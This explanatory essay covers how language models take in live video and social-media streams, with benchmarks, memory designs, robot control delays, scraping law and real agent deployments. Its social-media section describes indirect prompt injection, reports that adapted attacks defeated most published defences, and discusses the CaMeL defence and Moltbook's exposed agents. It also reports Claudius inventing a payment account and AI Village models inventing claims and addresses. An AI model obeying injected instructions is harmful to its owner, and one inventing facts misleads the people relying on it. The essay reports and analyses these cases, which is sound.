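Google's guide warns that the default rate can miss details in fast action. *FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters with 306 questions about sports, games, animals and other fast scenes. It includes only questions that a model could not answer from two frames a second. In one video, somebody removes a wooden board that separates two metal rods, the rods touch, and sparks fly. When asked for the cause, Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't mention the board. It described a short circuit in a high-voltage capacitor, which anyone could guess from the sparks.

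Gemini 3.5 Flash still had the best score of the models tested without special help, at 50.7 per cent. An answer also counts as wrong if it comes too early or more than four seconds after the event, so the score measures timing as well as perception.

Sending more frames a second helped up to a point. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 32.9 per cent at 2 frames a second, 44.6 per cent at 24, and 42.1 per cent at 30. The score dropped at 30 because Hu and colleagues limited every model to the equivalent of 120 large frames, which cover a minute at 2 frames a second but only four seconds at 30. Between 24 and 30 frames a second, the model's score fell most on questions about things that had already happened.

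### Keeping up with an endless stream

Every fixed window eventually fills, so a system that watches all day has to leave something out. Researchers have tried several ways to choose what to omit.

One way to reduce the number of tokens is to discard or merge those that add little. TimeChat-Online, a streaming model from 2025, drops patches that barely differ from the same patch a moment earlier. According to *Foresight* (2026), one version keeps only 15.2 per cent of the tokens. This suits a milk shelf, where almost nothing changes for hours. But if the software compares each frame only with the previous one, it can miss a puddle that grows slowly, because no single change is large enough to keep.

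Another method keeps a sliding window of recent tokens and deletes the rest, but the simplest version fails in language models. When a model processes a new token, the weights it gives to the tokens in its window must add up to 1. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that models put much of this weight on the first few tokens, whatever they contain, apparently because spare weight has to be assigned to some token. If software deletes those tokens, the other weights shift and the output soon turns into nonsense. Keeping the first four tokens permanently as anchors, along with the recent ones, prevented this. StreamingVLM, a later system, applies the idea to video and keeps text for longer than pictures. The anchors don't help a model remember tokens that have left the window.

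A system can also store what it receives as text. *OneStreamer* (2026) turns the video into captions, condenses them into summaries, and answers from these notes and the 16 most recent frames. A sentence such as "the barista restocked the shelf at 9:40" takes perhaps 15 tokens, while a minute of frames takes about 15,000. But the notes include the leak only if the model selected it as a detail to record.

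External memory stores more and retrieves only part of it. *Visual-State Graph Memory for Streaming Video Understanding* (Mahdizadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write the memory and another to read it. Every few seconds, the first model lists the objects in the scene and how they relate, such as "mechanic, holding, screwdriver", briefly describes each object, and summarizes what is happening in one sentence. If the screwdriver is listed again in a similar relation, the software adds the new description and its time to the existing entry. Otherwise, it creates a new entry. It also keeps a small cropped image of each described object. When somebody asks a question, the software finds the entries whose latest descriptions best match it and gives them to the second model with as many recent frames as still fit.

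In one of their examples, a user asks which tool tightened a screw 79 seconds earlier. The recent frames no longer show it, but a stored caption records it. The writer stores captions before the question is asked, so one memory can serve many questions, but it may also leave out details that a later question needs. In the café, if the writer described the carton only as "white, upright" on Thursday, the reader has little information to use when the owner asks on Friday when the leak started. The small picture might still show the leak, if the resolution was high enough.

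The last method is to run the large model only when a small network, which processes every frame, detects a relevant event. Motion-sensing security cameras have long done something similar. The method can save a great deal of computation, but its selection of events depends on the less capable network.

### How well streaming systems score

In two widely used benchmarks, a video stops at some moment and the system answers a question about it using only what came before. *StreamingBench* (2024) has 4,500 questions on 900 videos. *OVO-Bench* (2025) separates questions about the present from questions about the past, and includes some that a system can answer only after waiting for something to happen.

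In April 2026, Shen, Tian and colleagues tested whether elaborate memory was worth the added complexity in *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding*. They gave ordinary models only the last few frames, sampled once a second. The table shows their results on OVO-Bench, along with a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from *StreamScout* (2026). Each figure is the plain average across task types.

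| System | Questions about the present | Questions about the past |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, last 8 frames | 82.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, last 4 frames | 81.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1, 64 frames | 77.2% | 58.1% |
| HERMES-7B, compressed memory | 69.0% | 49.4% |

HERMES had been the strongest published streaming system in the comparison, but a model given four frames beat it even on questions about the past, partly because that model is newer and better. An older model from the family HERMES builds on also beat it with four frames, by 78.4 to 69.0 per cent on questions about the present and 51.9 to 49.4 per cent on questions about the past.

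More history can even make a model's answers worse. When Shen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B 16 frames instead of 4, its score on questions about the past rose from 54.0 to 56.4 per cent, but its score on questions about the present fell from 81.4 to 77.9. So some questions in these benchmarks that seem to test memory don't require it, and extra history can distract the model. To address this, Mahdizadeh and colleagues gave their system no more tokens than the recent frames alone would use. They report better answers about the past without a loss on the present, for open models of various sizes.

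On the real-time part of StreamingBench, people score 91.5 per cent. The best model in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 75.7. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 80.6 with four frames in April 2026, and a specially trained version in *Supervising the Visible State* (2026) reached 80.5 in October, also with four frames. The trained version did worst at counting, where it scored 42 per cent and people scored 91. A system with four frames can't count earlier events, but even systems that sampled the whole video once a second scored only around 50 per cent on counting. That is discouraging for an owner who wants to know how many cartons went out today, though a single clear picture of the shelf is an easier case.

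The comparison with people is not quite fair. *Foresight* points out that the people in OVO-Bench watched the videos at the normal 24 to 30 frames a second, so some of the gap may come from the input the models received rather than how they processed it. Most of the systems are also small open models, so the scores probably understate what the largest models of late 2026 could do.

These benchmarks also reveal little about continuous use. *StreamingEval* (2026) argues that accuracy alone doesn't show how long a system takes to answer. *AURA* (2026), which presents an always-on video assistant, reports that a rival model in its live mode often went silent, and sometimes gave irrelevant answers once a stream had lasted more than two minutes.

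### Acting before the picture is out of date

A delay of a few seconds is harmless when ordering milk. But a model that takes one second to answer is more than half a second too late to catch the glass, even if it receives the perfect frame the moment the glass starts to fall.

Balancing is harder still because every correction affects the next. Imagine a robot balancing a stick of length L upright on its hand. For small tilts, the stick falls according to

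θ″ = (3g / 2L) θ

Here θ is the angle from vertical, θ″ is its acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A one-metre stick that starts at rest with a tilt of 1 degree reaches 1.3 degrees after 0.2 seconds and about 23 degrees after one second. A model with a one-second delay would therefore be correcting for a 1-degree tilt when the stick is already at about 23 degrees.

Suppose the controller moves the hand in proportion to the tilt and to how fast the tilt is changing. It can then keep the stick up only if the total delay is less than

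√(4L / 3g)

A controller can balance a one-metre stick without predicting its movement only if its delay is less than 0.37 seconds. With a delay of one second, the stick would have to be more than 7.4 metres long. People respond with a delay of about 0.2 seconds, so the stick must be at least about 30 centimetres long, which helps to explain why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. A controller that predicts the stick's movement can do better in principle, but errors in its prediction grow as fast as the tilt does.

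Robot builders deal with this by pairing a large, slow model with a small, fast one. In the version of Gemini Robotics that Google DeepMind described in 2025, a large model on remote servers processes the camera images and the instruction in under 0.16 seconds. A smaller network on the robot turns the result into a short sequence of movement commands. Getting from image to movement takes about 0.25 seconds, but the robot still receives 50 commands a second because it carries out one sequence while the large model works on the next image. At that rate, a sequence has to contain at least 13 commands to cover the delay.

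Figure AI's Helix, also from 2025, divides the work differently. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second. The small network combines the large one's latest output with fresh camera images, so it can correct a grip without waiting for the large one to update.

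Watt's governor is an extreme case of the fast half, since it corrects the engine continuously and never interprets anything. But a fast controller can only do what its training or the slow model has prepared it for. By the time Gemini Robotics could start responding to the falling glass, the glass would have dropped 31 centimetres, leaving the robot less than 0.2 seconds to get its hand underneath. The robot would have a better chance of catching it if the slow model had detected earlier that the glass was near the edge.

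Delay is a strong example for the engineering claim because people know what kind of solution works and have built it. The remaining task is to notice the glass near the edge in time.

### Ten bits a second

People also have to choose what to notice, on a larger scale. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, which gives 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for activities as different as video gaming and memorising the order of a pack of cards.

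The 10-bit figure counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that this leaves out much of what a brain does, such as the rapid and mostly unconscious control that keeps a body upright. Robots with two controllers have a similar division, and the 10 bits mainly describe the brain's counterpart to the slow controller. The billion-bit figure is for the eye's receptors. By the estimate used earlier, each eye passes on about 10 million bits a second, so the eye reduces the data about a hundredfold and the brain reduces it by another factor of about a million.

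The café model has to discard even more. An order for between 0 and 400 cartons contains at most 8.6 bits, and the model places perhaps one a day. The new webcam records about 4 × 10^13 bits in that time. The system's main task is therefore to discard input, and a camera with ten times the resolution would mostly add to what it has to discard.

That doesn't yet show that selecting is difficult. A thermostat also reduces a constantly changing temperature to one bit, but this is easy because its designers knew that only the temperature mattered. The café owner can't list everything that matters in advance, because the streak of milk is irrelevant until the day a carton leaks.

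### Whether a system can learn what to notice

This is an old worry in artificial intelligence. In 1984, Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The designers have taught it to ignore irrelevant facts, and it's still listing thousands of facts to ignore when the bomb goes off.

Current models weigh all the tokens in the window in parallel rather than working through such a list. The weights depend on what proved useful in training, and this handles relevance in text well enough that Dennett's robot now looks dated. But it covers only what is already in the window, so somebody or something still has to decide which frames to put there.

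Models can make part of that decision themselves. Google offers an "agentic" mode for stored video in which the model consults the transcript, selects parts of the video and chooses their frame rate and resolution. Google reports up to 88 per cent fewer tokens and about 7 per cent better results on long videos. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* points out that the two figures come from different tests, and that the test with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy. Even so, the model used far fewer tokens without losing accuracy, so it is choosing fairly well.

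Choosing is harder when the video is live. Hu and colleagues let models ask for a higher frame rate by writing a short code word. They compared this with an ideal version in which people had marked the right moments in advance.

| Frames the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a second throughout | 50.7% | 32.9% |
| 30 a second when the model asked | 52.2% | 38.3% |
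| 30 a second at the moments people marked | 57.5% | 40.7% |
| 30 a second throughout | 55.3% | 42.1% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that deciding when to look closer is the central open challenge. Gemini's results support them, since its own requests to look closer gained 1.5 points and perfect requests, at the marked moments, would have gained 6.8. But the marked moments also serve as the test of perfect input described earlier, and Gemini still failed on more than four questions in ten when given them, so most of its errors on this benchmark remained.

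When a model watching live video requests more frames, the request affects only later frames, so it comes too late to capture a glass that has already fallen. A simple remedy for part of this problem is a recorder that always keeps the last 30 seconds at the full frame rate. The model would then be able to look back, much as Google's agentic mode does with stored video. The storage costs almost nothing, and only the frames the model requests use tokens.

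The benchmarks also make selection easier than in the café, because they come with questions. Someone who asks what caused the sparks has already told the model that the sparks matter. The owner can do something similar with a standing instruction to report leaks and empty shelves, though it covers only the events she thought of. Mahdizadeh and colleagues have a version of their memory system that records mainly what is relevant to such an instruction.

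For other events, a system could look more closely at whatever it failed to predict. LeCun's design predicts the compressed code of the next image, not the image itself. Comparing this prediction with the code of the image that arrives gives a measure of surprise with little extra computation. A puddle on a normally dry shelf would be surprising, if the code preserves it. But surprising events aren't always important. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching whatever it predicted badly in a maze, then added a television that showed random pictures. The program explored much more slowly, because it could always get more surprise by changing the channel. A café also has many unpredictable things that don't matter, such as customers walking past the shelf.

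The result of the system's own work is a more promising signal. Developers could reward a model for keeping the shelf stocked and penalise it for every frame it requests. A leak eventually leaves the shelf short of milk, so training would favour models that use a few extra tokens to examine a wet shelf. This plan needs no new ideas and would probably work for problems that come up often, so selection for these problems is an engineering task.

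Rare problems are different. A café might have a cracked carton every month but a broken refrigerator only once in ten years, and a model can't learn from a reward that arrives so rarely, so it has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, from text about spoiled milk or from thousands of other shops. Large models do carry over knowledge in this way, which is a reason for optimism, but the streaming benchmarks don't test it because someone always chooses the questions in advance. A fair test would run for weeks without any questions, then count how many of the events that turned out to matter had been reported in time.

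## Social media and news streams as input

The café model received the street festival announcement in a post. The announcement could not have come from the webcam or the model's training text. Posts and news articles report road closures, strikes and people's plans within minutes, often from places where the owner has no camera. They are also text, so the model doesn't need an image network to process them. But unlike a webcam frame of the shelf, a post contains what its author chose to write, so it may be false. Its author also may not be typical of the café's customers.

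### Getting the posts

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets anyone receive everything its users publish. Bluesky's developer guide *Jetstream* describes a service that sends out each post, like and deletion as it happens, without requiring a login. A program can request only posts, or the activity of up to 10,000 chosen accounts. In August 2026 the company began requiring a token for downloads from its archive, which use a lot of bandwidth, but said it had no plans to require one for the live stream (Bluesky, 2026).

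This stream is small compared with video. *Jetstream* (Jaz, 2024) reports that daily traffic rose from about 24 gigabytes to more than 232 when Brazil banned Twitter in 2024 and many people moved to Bluesky. The higher figure is only about 21 million bits a second, a tenth of what the cheap camera described earlier produces before compression. Bluesky's *Relay Operational Updates* mentions sustained traffic of over 2,000 events a second, while at another time the developer mackuba measured between 300 and 700 during the day.

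The technical problems mostly come from lost connections. After a program reconnects, it may receive some events twice and has to recognise the repeats. The developer notes *atproto and bluesky* describe a fault that could skip up to a second of events (about 1,000) and suggest running two overlapping connections to avoid gaps.

In 2026, X (formerly Twitter) listed a price of $0.005 for each post a program reads and $0.015 for each post it writes, or $0.20 if the post contains a link. X also limits customers on this plan to 3 million posts a month. Suppose a network carries 50 new posts a second, averaging 40 tokens each, for a total of 4.32 million posts and 173 million tokens a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash could process a day's posts for about $130 at its 2026 price. Reading those posts at X's prices would cost another $21,600, and a customer would reach the monthly limit after about 17 hours.

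A café needs far fewer posts, and 200 local ones a day would cost a dollar. The terms may be a bigger obstacle than the price. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that X intends this plan for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, and that commercial users still need an Enterprise plan. X also requires automated accounts to carry a label and forbids programs from collecting posts except through its official interface.

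Since June 2025, X's developer terms have also banned using posts to train large models (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*). Under the agreement updated in October (X, 2025), a model may read posts, but its developer may not train it on them. If a deleted post's author asks in writing, the model's owner has 24 hours to delete the stored copy, and so needs software that can find the post in the model's memory.

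When a developer connects Grok to posts on X, Grok searches them rather than receiving the whole stream, even though its maker, xAI, belongs to the same group of companies as X. According to xAI's *X Search*, Grok writes search queries, gets back the top or latest matches, and can then fetch the conversation around a post. xAI charges developers $5 per 1,000 posts, the same rate as X. At the token price in xAI's *Key Information*, processing a 40-token post with Grok 4.7 costs about a sixtieth as much as fetching it. A search finds only what its query covers, so Grok would find posts about the festival if it searched for events near the café, but not if it searched for milk.

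Reddit, a network of discussion forums, licenses its users' posts to OpenAI and Google, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly copying posts to train Claude. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) explains that a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court in March 2026 because claims such as breach of contract involve more than copyright. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, stresses that the ruling only decides which court will hear the case. Anthropic has not yet had to answer the allegations on their merits.

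Another Reddit lawsuit is about reading posts rather than training on them. Reddit accuses the AI search company Perplexity of using a tool from SerpApi to get past Google's checks for automated visitors and collect excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's search results. In July 2026, a judge allowed claims about getting past these checks to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026).

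According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants' central argument was that a measure doesn't control access if people can still read the same text. The judge disagreed and compared the checks to a door that uses face recognition to let in residents but not other visitors. If this reasoning stands, a page that anyone may read for free can still be off limits to the café model. The two courts differed on one point. The New York judge dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment claim because it was really a copyright claim, whereas the California judge had found that a similar claim was distinct from copyright.

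None of these barriers is conceptual, but the legal ones don't fit the engineering claim well. A better program can handle repeated events and lost connections, but improving the program doesn't secure permission to run it. Getting past every bot check solves the technical problem but makes the legal one worse.

### From millions of posts to one order

The café's software has to reduce 4.32 million posts to the few that might affect a milk order. Suppose one post in 10,000 is relevant, and a filter that needs little computing power classifies 99 per cent of posts correctly. The filter keeps 428 of the 432 relevant posts, but also about 43,200 irrelevant ones, so only 1 per cent of what it keeps is useful. A second filter with the same accuracy would leave about 423 relevant and 432 irrelevant posts if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the mistakes are often related.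 For example, both filters could wrongly keep a post about a festival on a street of the same name in another town.

The software then removes duplicates. It can use an event's identifier to recognise that the event arrived twice, but it has to compare the text to find copies that people made. One method counts the three-word sequences that two posts share. "Street festival on Mill Road this Saturday" has five sequences, and adding "at noon" to the end makes seven, including the original five. The two posts share 5 of 7 different sequences, or 71 per cent, and the software might treat anything above 60 per cent as a copy.

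Duplicate posts are not independent evidence. Suppose the model gives the festival a 10 per cent chance of taking place, and a post announcing it is twice as likely to appear if the festival is real. One post raises the probability to 18 per cent. Ten independent posts would raise it to 99 per cent, but if nine people merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 18 per cent. The number of copies is still a sign of how much interest the announcement attracted, so it makes sense to keep one copy and a count.

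Next, the software ranks the remaining posts by date, popularity or similarity to a question. To measure similarity, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software can then match the question "Will Saturday be busy?" to the post "They're closing Mill Road for the parade", although the two share no words. It can also retrieve last year's announcement, so it should check dates. The model receives perhaps twenty posts, because its context window is limited and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

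Finally, a model may condense the twenty posts into a sentence such as "festival on Saturday, large crowds expected". If the festival's organiser wrote most of them, the summary should include that fact, since organisers tend to expect large crowds. If an order turns out badly, the owner can repeat the test of perfect input with posts that an employee picked by hand.

### Why a large stream can still mislead

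A perfect pipeline would still cover only people who post. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much this can matter. Let f be the share of the population that we observe, σ the standard deviation of the quantity we want to average, and ρ the correlation between being observed and that quantity. The error of the observed average is then

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

A random sample of n people from a large population has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal and solving for n gives the *effective sample size*, the number of randomly chosen people who would be about as informative:

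n_eff ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

Meng's example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. If 1 per cent of eligible voters answer a survey, that is about 2.3 million people. With ρ = 0.005, they are worth only

(0.01 / 0.99) / 0.005² ≈ 404 random respondents

A correlation of 0.005 is tiny. If half the population supports a candidate, a correlation of this size means that 1.05 per cent of supporters answer the survey, compared with 0.95 per cent of everyone else. The survey then finds 52.5 per cent support, which is 2.5 points too high. The usual formula for a random sample of this size would give a margin of error of less than 0.1 points, so the survey would look far more accurate than it is.

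The correlation may be much higher on social media. Suppose the café's town has 100,000 adults, and 30 per cent of them plan to go to the festival. If 2,000 people post about their plans, and those who plan to go are three times as likely to post as the rest, then 56 per cent of those who post plan to go. Here ρ is about 0.08, and the 2,000 posts give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of three adults, so the owner would learn more by asking ten adults chosen at random.

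In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Valerie Bradley, Meng and colleagues checked official figures for the share of American adults who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine against estimates from three surveys. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses a week, gave reliable estimates. Its organisers recruited people by post and gave internet access to those who had none.

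The Facebook survey started from a random selection of the site's users. Its organisers adjusted the results for age and sex but not for education, and the people who answered differed from those who didn't. According to the study, a survey with 250,000 responses can end up no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, from the group that ran the Facebook survey, replied that its main purpose was to detect changes over time and differences between places. This is a reasonable defence, because a constant error disappears when one figure is subtracted from another. But the error grew as more people were vaccinated, so the survey also exaggerated the change. The café model could also compare this Friday's posts with last Friday's, provided the same sorts of people are posting.

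### What current news adds to forecasts

Researchers have measured the value of current text by having models predict events that happened after their training ended. They often grade the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues found that the best model without news scored 0.208. Their own system, which searched for news articles and had extra training in forecasting, scored 0.179, and the combined forecasts of people on prediction websites scored 0.149.

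More recent work also finds a benefit. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Nikhil Chandak and colleagues found that models made better predictions when given relevant articles. The articles came from a fixed archive so that the models couldn't find reports published after the event. That year, the investment firm Bridgewater reported that its AIA Forecaster, which searches the news, matched expert human forecasters on a public benchmark. It did worse than market prices on questions from busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the prices beat the prices alone, so the system contributed something that traders had missed.

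Chinmay Karkar and Paras Chopra found in 2025 that giving models news improved their predictions on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest headlines. Daniel Paleka and colleagues warned that tests on past events can make forecasting systems look better than they are. Even if a search engine returns only old articles, someone may have edited them since, and the ranking may favour topics that later became important.

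These studies mostly used news articles, which are usually edited, and questions written in advance. They are good evidence that current text helps a model answer a question it has been given, but weaker evidence that a stream of local posts would improve the café's milk orders. The owner could test that by comparing a few months of orders made with and without the posts.

### What training on posts can cost

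Reading posts doesn't change a model's weights, but a developer might want to train a model on them. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how much this can harm a model. From a million Twitter posts, they selected "junk" posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. They trained four models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or control posts. They then gave every model the same short training in following instructions.

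The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | No posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Keeping track of variables in long texts | 98.3 | 86.3 | 22.4 |
| Risk of following harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

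Most of the wrong answers to the science questions came from models that answered without reasoning first. Training on very short texts could plausibly explain this, but length wasn't the only cause. Junk posts that Xing and colleagues selected by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with control posts, while those selected by length alone lowered it by 10. After further training on instructions, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored 17 points below its original level.

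The results are less worrying for developers who train on a mixture of junk and better posts. When half the posts were junk, the science score was 69.3, about 3 points below the control. Xing and colleagues also ran a version in which another model selected sensational or superficial posts as the junk. In that version, replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts restored the score.

Training on the control posts also harmed the model. On a personality test, its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7, compared with 75.7 after training on junk. Some of the damage therefore came from training a small model only on tweets, whatever their quality. Large developers mix posts with far more text of other kinds, and the experiment doesn't show how junk would affect a model trained on such a mixture.

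### Posts with aims behind them

Other software often selects the posts a reader sees. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers a recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the time people spend watching videos. Crook argues that the system is strongly goal-directed but has no body and rarely acts unprompted, so people don't recognise it as an agent. They are therefore less likely to notice when its goal conflicts with their own.

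The café model has a similar problem if it reads posts sorted by popularity. In Meng's terms, the ranking changes ρ, because a post's content affects whether the model receives it. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest posts. A model that estimated the public mood from the algorithm's selection would overestimate the anger in people's posts. Sorting by date avoids this distortion, though it still leaves out everyone who doesn't post.

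Anyone can publish a post that tells an AI system reading it to ignore its owner and do something else, a technique called *indirect prompt injection*. It can work because the model receives the owner's instructions and the posts as tokens in the same context window. Training teaches the model to treat them differently but doesn't guarantee that it will. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences using attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

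A safer approach is to limit what a misled model can do. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design called CaMeL in 2025. One model plans the work using only the user's request, another reads the untrusted text but can't take actions, and ordinary software restricts where information from that text can go. In the café, the model that reads posts might report only how many extra customers to expect, and the ordering software could refuse to buy more than forty extra cartons. A malicious post then couldn't make the system send out the staff's phone numbers.

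This approach treats hostile instructions as an engineering problem, but it is less effective against lies. A false announcement of a festival contains no instruction, yet it affects the order because the owner wants the order to depend on what people post. The system has to judge whether the announcement is true, for example by checking the council's website, as a careful employee would.

An agent that posts also changes its own feed, so its outputs can return as inputs. Suppose the café model posts a prediction of a record crowd on Saturday, and a bakery's model paraphrases it. The café model may then treat the bakery's post as confirmation and order more milk. Software can easily filter out the café's own posts, but paraphrases by others are much harder to remove.

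These problems combine in Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant program with access to its users' emails and files. At regular intervals, they fetched instructions from the site, read posts and added their own. Within days, Moltbook reported having 1.5 million agents, and people on other networks were widely sharing posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or plot against humanity.

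The security company Wiz soon found that the site's database was open to anyone. It listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. Outsiders could also change existing posts, so they could have planted instructions for thousands of agents that had access to private files. The site fixed the fault after Wiz reported it.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting on their own. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at regular intervals, but a person telling it what to write disrupts the pattern. Li traced six of the phenomena that attracted the most attention and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement, one with an account whose timing was mixed, and two with accounts that had posted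 too little to classify. Four accounts had written about a third of all the comments Li collected. Someone studying the most popular posts to see how AI agents behave on their own would therefore have learned mostly about the people prompting them.

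## What happened when models were given real inputs and real controls

The café is imaginary, but since 2025 developers have connected language models to real shops, desktop computers and robots, and reported the results. Because the models already had these connections, a missing camera or ordering system rarely explains their failures.

### A shop run by Claude

The closest real counterpart to the café is the office shop that stocked up on tungsten cubes. Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes the shop's first phase. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, exchange messages with customers, keep notes, email a wholesaler and change prices at the checkout. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves for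 an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, though Claudius didn't know this.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days. Mumford wrote that the metal cubes bankrupted the account, but Anthropic reports only that they caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

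Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and customers could pay before Claudius ordered. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

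A second agent, acting as Claudius's manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

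Employees could still fool Claudius. One convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius then announced that a colleague called Mihir was the shop's actual chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom also quickly fell for manipulation.

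The first phase is evidence against the sufficiency claim, at least for Sonnet 3.7. The second phase partly supports the engineering claim, because results were much better when Anthropic added familiar remedies such as checklists and visible costs. But Anthropic also changed the model at the same time, so we can't tell how much the model and the tools each contributed. Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison either.

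In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna also chooses the products and prices, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. KTVU mentions problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders, which included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

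Accounts of the store's finances conflict. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying that Luna is making a profit. But *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, a trade blog post based on news reports, reports only $2,000 in revenue to date, which could hardly cover wages and rent in San Francisco. Backlund may have meant the margin on the goods sold. He also says in the blog post that Luna can do a shopkeeper's tasks individually but may lack "something more strategic".

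### Agents with their own computers

The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, gives several models a computer each, access to the internet, a shared chat and a common goal. In their first month, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They then tried to organise an event for 100 people, and 23 came to a park in San Francisco to hear a story the agents had written. The public can watch the agents live, so these results partly measure people's interest in the experiment. There was no human team with the same goals and audience to compare them with.

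Later that year, Claude models in the village wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or invented claims, but many never arrived because the models had also made up the addresses. In December the organisers asked the agents to perform acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found an unlisted address for the programmer Rob Pike in the records of his software contributions and sent him a thank-you letter, which infuriated him. The newer model was much better at finding an address, but it misjudged whether Pike would want the letter.

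*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a more systematic test than the village, which has no fixed scoring. It has 108 office and creative tasks on a desktop computer, such as claiming travel expenses or rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing. An agent receives screenshots and can click, type and run code. It can also question a simulated user who knows some facts about the task. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

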